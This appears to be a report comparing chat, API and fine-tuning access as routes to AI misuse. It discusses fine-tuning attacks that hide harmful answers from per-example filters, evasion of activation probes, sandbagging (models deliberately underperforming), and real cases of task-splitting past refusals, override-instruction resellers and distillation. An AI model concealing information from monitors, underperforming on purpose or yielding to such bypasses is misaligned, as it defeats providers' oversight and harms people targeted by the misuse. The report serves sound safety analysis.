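Most screening checks whether a single training example, or a single exchange with the tuned model, is harmful. Davies and colleagues argue that no check of this kind can be sufficient, however good the classifier. They assume that providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a moderator's request to label a dangerous message, and that the model has several natural ways to word a harmless reply.

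Under these assumptions, a customer can train the model to signal the answer to a harmful question through its choice of wording. Each reply is appropriate on its own, and the original model might well have written it, but the customer knows how to read the answer from the wording. The harmful information appears only in the pattern across many examples, so a filter that blocked any one of them would also have to block honest customers who send the same thing.

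A filter that reads the request and the answer together, which Glukhov and colleagues' proof did not cover, doesn't solve this problem, because the customer teaches the model the disguise during training and the later request doesn't have to mention it. An API customer without fine-tuning can't train the model this way.

Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack through OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions about explosive devices. Both versions got GPT-4o to signal the right answer to 98.4% of 61 new questions. When the researchers added their own monitor for policy violations and suspicious behaviour, the scores fell to 96.7% and 82.0%. Scores for two older attacks, which hid harmful text in a code, fell much further, from 62.3% to 16.4% and from 90.2% to 34.4%. Filters on single exchanges can therefore make cruder attacks much less effective.

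In practice, this attack yields very little. Each answer is a choice among four options, which is two bits of information. Davies and colleagues suggest that a model could spell out a longer answer one letter at a time, but they didn't test this, and a page of 2,000 letters would take 2,000 requests, leaving a long record for account-level monitoring. They also built their question set partly by jailbreaking other models to agree on the answers, so in this case fine-tuning revealed nothing that a prompt could not. They don't consider the attack the most practical one.

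A provider could look for the pattern by comparing many examples from the same customer, but this is harder if the customer varies the signal. GPT-4o mini learned to use nine different wordings for each answer with little loss of accuracy. Honest customers also often have large data sets in which some wordings recur by chance.

### Monitoring the tuned model's internal activity

Because any check before release can miss an attack, providers also filter what customers do with the tuned model. Sel and colleagues conclude that filters that read only text are unreliable once an attacker can fine-tune the model. They found more promise in probes of the model's internal activity. The model has to represent a request's meaning to answer it, whatever the text looks like, and a probe may detect that meaning.

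*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared three monitors on seven models trained for the study to communicate harmful content in code. The first monitor was a separate, unmodified model that read the customer's messages. The second was the tuned model itself, which is a poor monitor because the attacker has trained it. The third, a probe, detected more than 99% of the harmful requests with low to moderate false-alarm rates, and did better than the other two at every false-alarm rate.

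Sel and colleagues are more cautious about this result because the probe learned from particular kinds of code, and a provider may not know in advance which kind an attacker will use. Youstra and colleagues left some kinds out of the probe's training and found that it still detected them. But an attacker might also train a model to hide its internal activity. Sel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which attackers reduced detection by probes from 100% to zero.

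Neither the auditing agent nor Youstra and colleagues' probe has been tested against Davies and colleagues' attack. A probe might detect the harmful question inside the model, since the model has to work out the answer before signalling it. But it might equally flag an honest moderator's request, which contains the same dangerous text.

### Protecting refusals during training

A company that runs a fine-tuning service controls the training, so it has options that the developer of an open-weight model loses on release. It can limit how long training lasts, mix in examples of refusals, or restrict how far the model's behaviour may change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer, where refusal training has most of its effect.

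A hosted service can limit how long a customer trains a model, whereas someone with the weights can train for as long as they like. This matters because longer training can undo the defences that developers train into a model before release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six such defences on four open-weight models by continuing the harmful training for three passes through the data. In most cases the resistance did not last, although one defence kept harmful answers low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

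Mixing in refusals takes little effort, judging by Guo and colleagues' success with ten examples, but they were repairing accidental damage. If an attacker trains a model to misbehave only on a secret signal, that behaviour may survive when the provider restores the model's ordinary refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. A provider would therefore need protection before, during and after training, and each layer costs money and inconveniences some honest customers.

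### What companies still offer

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which include four of the models that Murphy and colleagues attacked, on 14 January 2027.

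OpenAI's published schedule gives no reason for ending the service. One customer, in a forum post titled *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money and complained that the change made its products much less appealing.

Google Cloud still documents fine-tuning for Gemini models. In 2025 Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock. Microsoft's preview service for fine-tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini included a safety evaluation of the tuned model.

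A provider worried about these attacks can offer an API without fine-tuning. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered its best models through an API but let customers fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku. The fine-tuning results are therefore a reason to restrict fine-tuning or vet the customers who get it, but they don't show that a chat product is safer than an API without fine-tuning.

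## Capability elicitation and trials with people

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still needs good answers. Their quality depends partly on how people use the model, which may fail a task when asked once but solve it with the right tools and ten tries. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "capability elicitation". If the most effective methods require API access or further training, a chat product could limit what an attacker gains even after its safeguards fail.

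### From a plain prompt to further training

Testers usually start with a clear prompt and move on to methods that need more effort or more access.

| Method | Chat product | API without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prompting | Yes | Yes, with a custom system prompt |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Yes, typed or pasted | Yes, in bulk |
| Repeated attempts | Mostly by hand, within usage limits | Automated |
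| Tools and agent software | Provider's selection, plus services the user connects | Provider's tools and any software the customer writes |
| Further training | No | No |

Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. Repeated attempts help most when the user can check the results. Agent software lets a model work through a long task one action at a time, using the result of each action to choose the next. Further training requires a fine-tuning service or open weights, and someone with the weights can use every method in the table.

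In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published methods for improving a model that has already been trained. For each method, they estimated how much computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For most methods the estimate was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

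Those figures came from benchmarks, often ones that suited the method, and from models that did little by default. Providers have since built many of these methods into their products. Current models reason step by step without being told to, and chat products can search the web and run code. A chat user in 2026 therefore gets much of the improvement that took a programmer some work in 2023.

### Tests on models with hidden abilities

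Testers rarely know the best a model can do, so they can't easily tell whether their methods have reached it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building "password-locked" models, which they trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered it fully, and could also unlock abilities that the examples did not cover.

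*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, used models that were harder to unlock. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task. A chat user could have typed the prompts but not fine-tuned the models.

These results may make elicitation look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that success on an easy model mostly reflects that model's weakness. For misuse, the more important difference is that providers want paying customers to see what their models can do, so a commercial model may have little hidden ability to recover, apart from what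 its refusals block.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested how much harmful capability an attacker could draw out of gpt-oss before it published the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

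Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The trained model scored substantially higher on many biology tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version did better than human experts. The model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Taking its most common answer over many attempts did not help either.

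In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training improved its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added no more than four percentage points. In simulated company networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it had hints.

They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. A chat product with web search already provides the browser, so this evidence suggests that someone who gets past its refusals would gain little more in biology by moving to an API.

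The tests may still underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used simple agent software. They cite other work in which more elaborate software improved results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

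### Hacking with a larger budget

Repeated attempts helped gpt-oss with hacking, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching published code for weaknesses on their own computer could fail that many times, but an intruder in a company's live network would probably be noticed long before the last try.

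Newer models make better use of a large token budget, which is the amount of text they can generate while working. In March 2026 AISI reported on models carrying out simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. The models got further with larger budgets, and the improvement had not levelled off at the largest budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

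The models have also improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined several hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. So the zero scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same tools.

A budget of 100 million tokens is roughly 75 million words, so a model can use it all only if software keeps the model running without a person typing each message. An API customer can write that software, while a chat product's agent runs only as long as the provider allows. The limits of a chat product could therefore reduce a hacker's results even if the model never refused a request.

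### Training an open model on harmless answers

Users of a chat product cannot train its model, but they can save its answers and train a different model on them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could transfer dangerous ability when every answer was harmless.

They collected answers to ordinary chemistry questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a safeguarded model from 2024. They used these to fine-tune open-weight models that other people had already altered so that they did not refuse. Then they gave the fine-tuned models the eight chemical weapons tasks that Anthropic had used to test its constitutional classifiers. Their main measure is the share of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted version of the stronger model that the training closed:

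gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score)

If the open model scored 1, the stronger model 3 and the fine-tuned model 1.8, the training would have recovered 40% of the gap.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the actual figure was 38.8%. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers improved the results little and sometimes made them worse. Harmless answers from more distant sciences also helped much less, which suggests the models had learned some chemistry and not just the style of a better model.

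The gains were larger when a stronger model wrote the answers. With answers from Claude Opus 4, the same Llama model closed 71.1% of its original gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More data also helped, though performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000.

Safeguards reduced the effect but did not prevent it. In a separate comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and training on harmless ones recovered 33.7%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the benefit. The difference between using answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Claude Opus 4 was larger.

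Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a version of Claude guarded by constitutional classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their original questions, even though these were harmless. They still obtained about 4,000 usable answers on everyday subjects, and these worked as well as answers from an unguarded model (49.0% of the gap recovered, against 47.2%). The classifiers screen for dangerous exchanges, and these were harmless. A provider would have to refuse a lot of ordinary science to prevent this use.

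The scores call for some caution because an AI model graded the answers. It compared each one with reference answers, one part of the task at a time. Across 120 pairs of answers, the grader agreed with human experts on which was better 88% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the grader lowered the score only about half the time, and in chemistry one undetected mistake can make a whole procedure useless.

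Recovering the whole gap would also mean only that a model wrote instructions as good as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody in the study tried to carry out any instructions, so the percentages don't measure progress towards a weapon.

### Whether message limits would stop this

Most of the experiments used 5,000 questions and answers. A program could collect them through an API without supervision. The whole set was 9.7 million tokens, which would have cost less than $150 at Anthropic's price of $15 per million tokens of Claude 3.5 Sonnet output.

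The work would be slow but possible through a chat page. Participants in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge sent about 80 messages an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 63 hours to send 5,000 questions, and a little over six hours to send the 500 that were enough for some of the tasks. With a limit of 50 messages a day, 5,000 questions would take 100 days and 500 would take 10 days. Using ten accounts would cut those times to 10 days and one day.

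Software can also operate a chat page, as it did in Wang and colleagues' paired tests. A provider can try to detect and block such software, and is more likely to notice its traffic in a chat product than in an API. Thousands of narrow technical questions are unusual for a chat user but normal for a business that processes documents through an API. The attacker can make the pattern less obvious by spreading the questions over many accounts, as real distillation campaigns have done.

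Message limits would therefore mainly delay a patient attacker and discourage a casual one. They would hinder someone more if that person needed 10,000 examples or wanted to repeat the process whenever a better model came out. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could vet users before giving them access to advanced scientific abilities, or check who their customers are. Providers could apply either measure to a chat product or an API.

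### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All the results so far measure what a model can write. Whether the model makes people more capable depends on what they can do with the text. Researchers call the improvement due to AI "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the materials so that nobody could make anything dangerous. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which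 materials to use.

The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Based on its release date, GPT-5 became available in the seventh week, though the researchers also say participants began using it in week five. Participants worked in a web browser and could switch between models.

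The models ran without separate safety classifiers but may have kept their refusal training, so they were not helpful-only models like those in some company trials.

The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

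The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

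The participants used far less than a chat product offers. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded a picture. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text describes poorly. Automated requests or a custom system prompt would have done little to help someone learn to handle a pipette.

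Better tools might have helped participants assemble DNA, a task on which the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. An API customer with programming skills could connect a model to such software, but a provider could also build it into a chat product.

### Novices working on a computer

AI helped much more when novices only had to answer questions or write code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

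Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two groups. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. Many novices therefore failed to get the best available answer through ordinary conversation, and extra API controls would not have fixed that. But a skilled person could write software that does the prompting and give it to people who lack the skill.

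Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that safeguards barely hinder misuse. But the participants were answering benchmark questions on subjects with legitimate uses, and a filter aimed at weapons would have been less likely to block those questions than an open request for a weapon.

### Company trials with safeguards removed

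AI companies have mostly tested whether people can write a better plan, which is safer to study than whether they can carry one out. Some gave participants a helpful-only model to measure how much it could help if every safeguard failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon and lists earlier ones. The table covers the main planning trials.

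| Trial | Participants | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Unnamed models from 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4; the experts' version had no safeguards | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3, both safeguarded and helpful-only | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's |
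| Amazon, 2026 | 527 people | Unreleased Amazon model | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, but describes the result as too small to be conclusive. Only the experts had a version without safeguards, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). The experts also knew more biology, so the study cannot show whether the difference was due to safeguards or expertise.

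Anthropic's 2024 trial came closer to testing safeguards directly because it included both kinds of model. But it split 30 people among three groups, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high, which is a large difference, but each group had only eight to ten people, so chance could have strongly affected the result. The trial also had no group using the model with its safeguards in place, so it did not measure how much of Claude's help the safeguards would prevent.

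Anthropic later ran a similar trial in which people wrote a virology protocol. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an online wiki, reports an average of 11.6 critical failures with the internet alone, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Using a newer model made a clear difference, as it also did with training on harmless answers.

Amazon's trial was much larger. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans improved that much. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the improvement was no longer material in a follow-up test. Better safeguards therefore removed a measured risk without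 changing how people accessed the model, but Amazon changed both safeguards together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

### No clear test of the access form

These trials compared people who had AI with people who did not, or one model with another. None clearly assigned people at random to a chat product or an API. Anthropic's virology trial may be a partial exception. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that an "agentic" version of the model had the highest average score, 0.68, against 0.27 for the control group. The trial tested one of the things that wider access can add only if that score came from people who had been randomly given agent tools, rather than from the model working alone.

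*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared safeguards across different ways of accessing biology assistants, but tested them with benchmark questions instead of people. Two of the six setups met the study's main standard for separating risky requests from legitimate ones. Both did so because of how the same underlying Claude model behaved, not because of added safeguards.

A trial comparing a chat product with an API would need many people if the difference between them were small. Suppose 5% of novices completed a laboratory project with the chat product and 10% did so with the API. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Trials of computer tasks would need fewer people, because each person can attempt many tasks.

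The researchers would also have to ensure that each group used only its assigned type of access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, warns that people in a control group may use commercial AI after hours. Similarly, anyone in the chat group could buy an API account. The trial would also need people who can program, because most novices would probably use the API much as they would use a chat page.

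## Observed misuse and the alternatives open to attackers

Real attackers choose how they access a model, so their choices are some evidence of how useful each form of access is to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have published accounts of people they caught misusing their models, and some of these include how the person accessed the model. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

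The table lists ten cases. Microsoft reported the stolen Azure keys, and Google reported the malware that contacts Gemini. OpenAI reported the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes. Anthropic reported the other seven and published the first two in August and November 2025.

| Actor | Purpose | Access form | How it came to light | What stopped it |
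|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, 2025 | Data theft and extortion, at least 17 organisations | Claude Code, a coding agent | Anthropic's investigators | Account bans |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Espionage, about 30 targets | Claude Code | Suspicious account activity | Bans over about ten days, after some break-ins |
| Unknown malware author, 2025 | Malware that has Gemini rewrite its code | API, called by the malware | Google found samples of the code | Google disabled the author's access during testing |
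| Storm-2139, a group selling access, 2024 | Banned images, including sexual images of celebrities | Stolen keys to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Microsoft traced the misuse to customers' keys | Revoked access and a court-ordered website seizure |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement, 2025 | Discrediting Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT | OpenAI's investigators | ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead |
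| Iranian developer, 2026 | Malware and phishing pages | Free Claude.ai accounts | Not stated | Account bans |
| One person in Bangladesh, 2026 | Fabricated political news | Script calling the API, 29 accounts | Anthropic's investigators | Bans, though Anthropic expects a return |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Breaking into political parties and media | Stolen API keys | Not stated | Anthropic's intervention, after a month of activity |
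| Chinese dating-app studio, 2026 | Romance fraud | API, through resellers | Not stated | Account bans |
| Platform serving virologists, 2026 | Reaching Claude from blocked countries | API, through resellers and intermediaries | A biology filter blocked a grant application | Bans, but the operator was back within days |

### What people did with ordinary chat

OpenAI's reports are largely about ChatGPT accounts, and the people in the following cases all got something they wanted from the chat product. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes romance scams and several covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that were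 promoting a self-described "expert community".

Although chat users can't automate the model itself, they can ask it to write programs that automate other parts of an operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that had ChatGPT create comments and political cartoons about American technology policy. The accounts also requested code that would log in to several social media platforms and manage the replies there.

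The Iranian developer in the table got much further. Using free Claude.ai accounts, the developer built fake login pages, tools for copying mailboxes, and a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. Glukhov and colleagues had described this kind of task splitting in theory, and it did not require API access. The developer used Claude to build and test the tools but not to run live attacks.

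In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, had it remove clothing from pictures of real women or put the women in sexual scenes. This may be the most widespread misuse of a consumer AI product. Fortune (2026) reports that it happened "at scale" before xAI added restrictions. Users didn't need a system prompt or programming skill. The product's reach made the harm possible, so a chat-only release would not have reduced it.

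### What automation and coding agents added

The dating-app studio depended on automation. Over two weeks in April 2026, it ran more than 4,700 invented personas. They sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day, to at least 25,000 people who thought they were talking to humans. With an illustrative limit of 50 messages a day per account, the studio would have needed about 3,400 accounts on a chat product and a way to operate them all.

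The studio also used the system prompt, whose instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single conversation. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

In other API cases, the automation was mostly a convenience. Each request from the Bangladeshi operator's program was for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 requests. One person could have typed these into a chat page in a day or two.

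Coding agents are hard to classify as either chat products or direct model access. Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on the user's own computer and is sold both by subscription and through the API. The 2025 extortionist used it to break into networks, sort the stolen files and write ransom demands. In the espionage case, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in at a few decision points. A provider that closed its API but still offered such an agent by subscription would have left this route open.

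Malware that queries a model while it runs is the clearest case of a technique that needs an API, because the program has to send its own requests. The sample Google found contained a key to the Gemini API. Google also described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, but closing the Gemini API would not have affected it because it got its commands from the open-weight model Qwen through an API run by Hugging Face.

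### Which cases become public

We can't tell from the number of published cases which form of access people misuse more. Far more people use chat products than APIs, so chat could account for most of the cases and still be safer per user. Suppose a provider found ten cases among ten million chat users and five among 100,000 API customers. Chat would have twice as many cases, but misuse would be 50 times as common among API customers.

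Providers can also monitor some customers' use more easily than others'. The platform for virologists sent requests through a service with zero data retention, which means nobody keeps a copy of the conversation for later review. An investigator can usually read a chat user's history but would find little on a misuser who used such a service.

Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic presents its 2026 cases as the "most notable and novel" it found, not as typical ones. In a separate study of malicious hacking, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to assess. Many reports mention "accounts" without specifying whether the person used chat, an API or both. The cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it happens.

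### Stolen keys and rented models

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer, and anyone who has it can use that customer's account. The French-speaking hacktivist wrote a program that found keys companies had accidentally left in public software packages and switched between them, so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' normal requests. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters took a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks against other targets. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the rightful owner.

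Chat accounts can be stolen too. When someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a session token, which keeps them signed in. A thief who copies the token can use the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released in August 2026. The data contained thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys. The comparison is rough because some of the tokens were for general services such as Google's, but a provider that withdrew its API would still have to deal with stolen accounts.

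Other criminals rent access to models and resell it. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined Kriminal, a website that advertises an AI with no filters. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found from the site's code that Kriminal has no model of its own. It sends most requests to Grok through xAI's API, adding instructions meant to override the model's safeguards, and returns the answers under its own name. For some tasks it uses Llama and Mistral models through OpenRouter. It also offers Claude, though the code doesn't show where it gets that access.

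Kriminal sells subscriptions, payable in cryptocurrency, that range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. It claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* cautions that these figures come from the site itself. Even if they are accurate, they average only about eight messages per user.

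The buyers see a chat page, so only the reseller needs to know how to use an API or write a jailbreak. This removes much of the protection that a technical interface gives against misuse by unskilled people. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier tool like Kriminal, from 2025, that was also Grok with a replaced system prompt.

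If xAI had offered Grok only as a chat product, Kriminal would have lost its main supplier and its control over the system prompt. It could still have sent all its requests to the other models it rents. ThreatDown notes that each supplier sees only its own part of the business, so the payment company sees a payment but not what it bought. But xAI receives the requests themselves, and Kriminal attaches the same instructions to each one. By monitoring accounts, xAI should have a fair chance of recognising that pattern without withdrawing the whole API.

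### Distillation on an industrial scale

The largest documented misuse of hosted models is distillation by rival developers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of it, and Anthropic's September report added more. The table gives the accounts Anthropic mentions. In some rows, these accounts belong to only part of the campaign.

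| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
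| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Some of these exchanges began as requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. The companies passed these requests to Claude and returned its answers, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sometimes using an American one. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations for training.

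At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 50 messages a day per account, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts to keep up that volume. But the smaller campaigns used each account at about the rate of a chat user. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 exchanges per account per day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over its 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day each. A message limit set for ordinary users would not have affected either campaign.

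Distillers don't depend entirely on APIs. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) says they use the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and resellers, but also premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. Some companies don't query the model at all. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

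OpenAI has had the same problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a campaign that began in early July and aimed at the model's private reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking any encryption. OpenAI connected part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and OpenAI has asked Congress for tighter export controls, so outsiders have reason to want more proof than either accuser has published.

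### What bans and identity checks achieved

Bans often interrupted these operations without ending them. When Anthropic closed one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the other group. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Five months later, Anthropic counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but being exposed and banned didn't stop DeepSeek.

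The operator of the platform for virologists returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer chat subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists using the platform meant harm.

A ban can also come too late. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used the model to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local computers with a local model, so closing the account had no effect on it.

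In the earlier model of attempts and bans, the attacker's success depended heavily on how easily they could replace an account, and these cases suggest that doing so is often easy. Providers have responded by trying to remove many accounts at once. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against them. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on OpenAI's campaign against distillation, reports that the company bans entire networks of accounts, removing thousands and sometimes tens of thousands a week.

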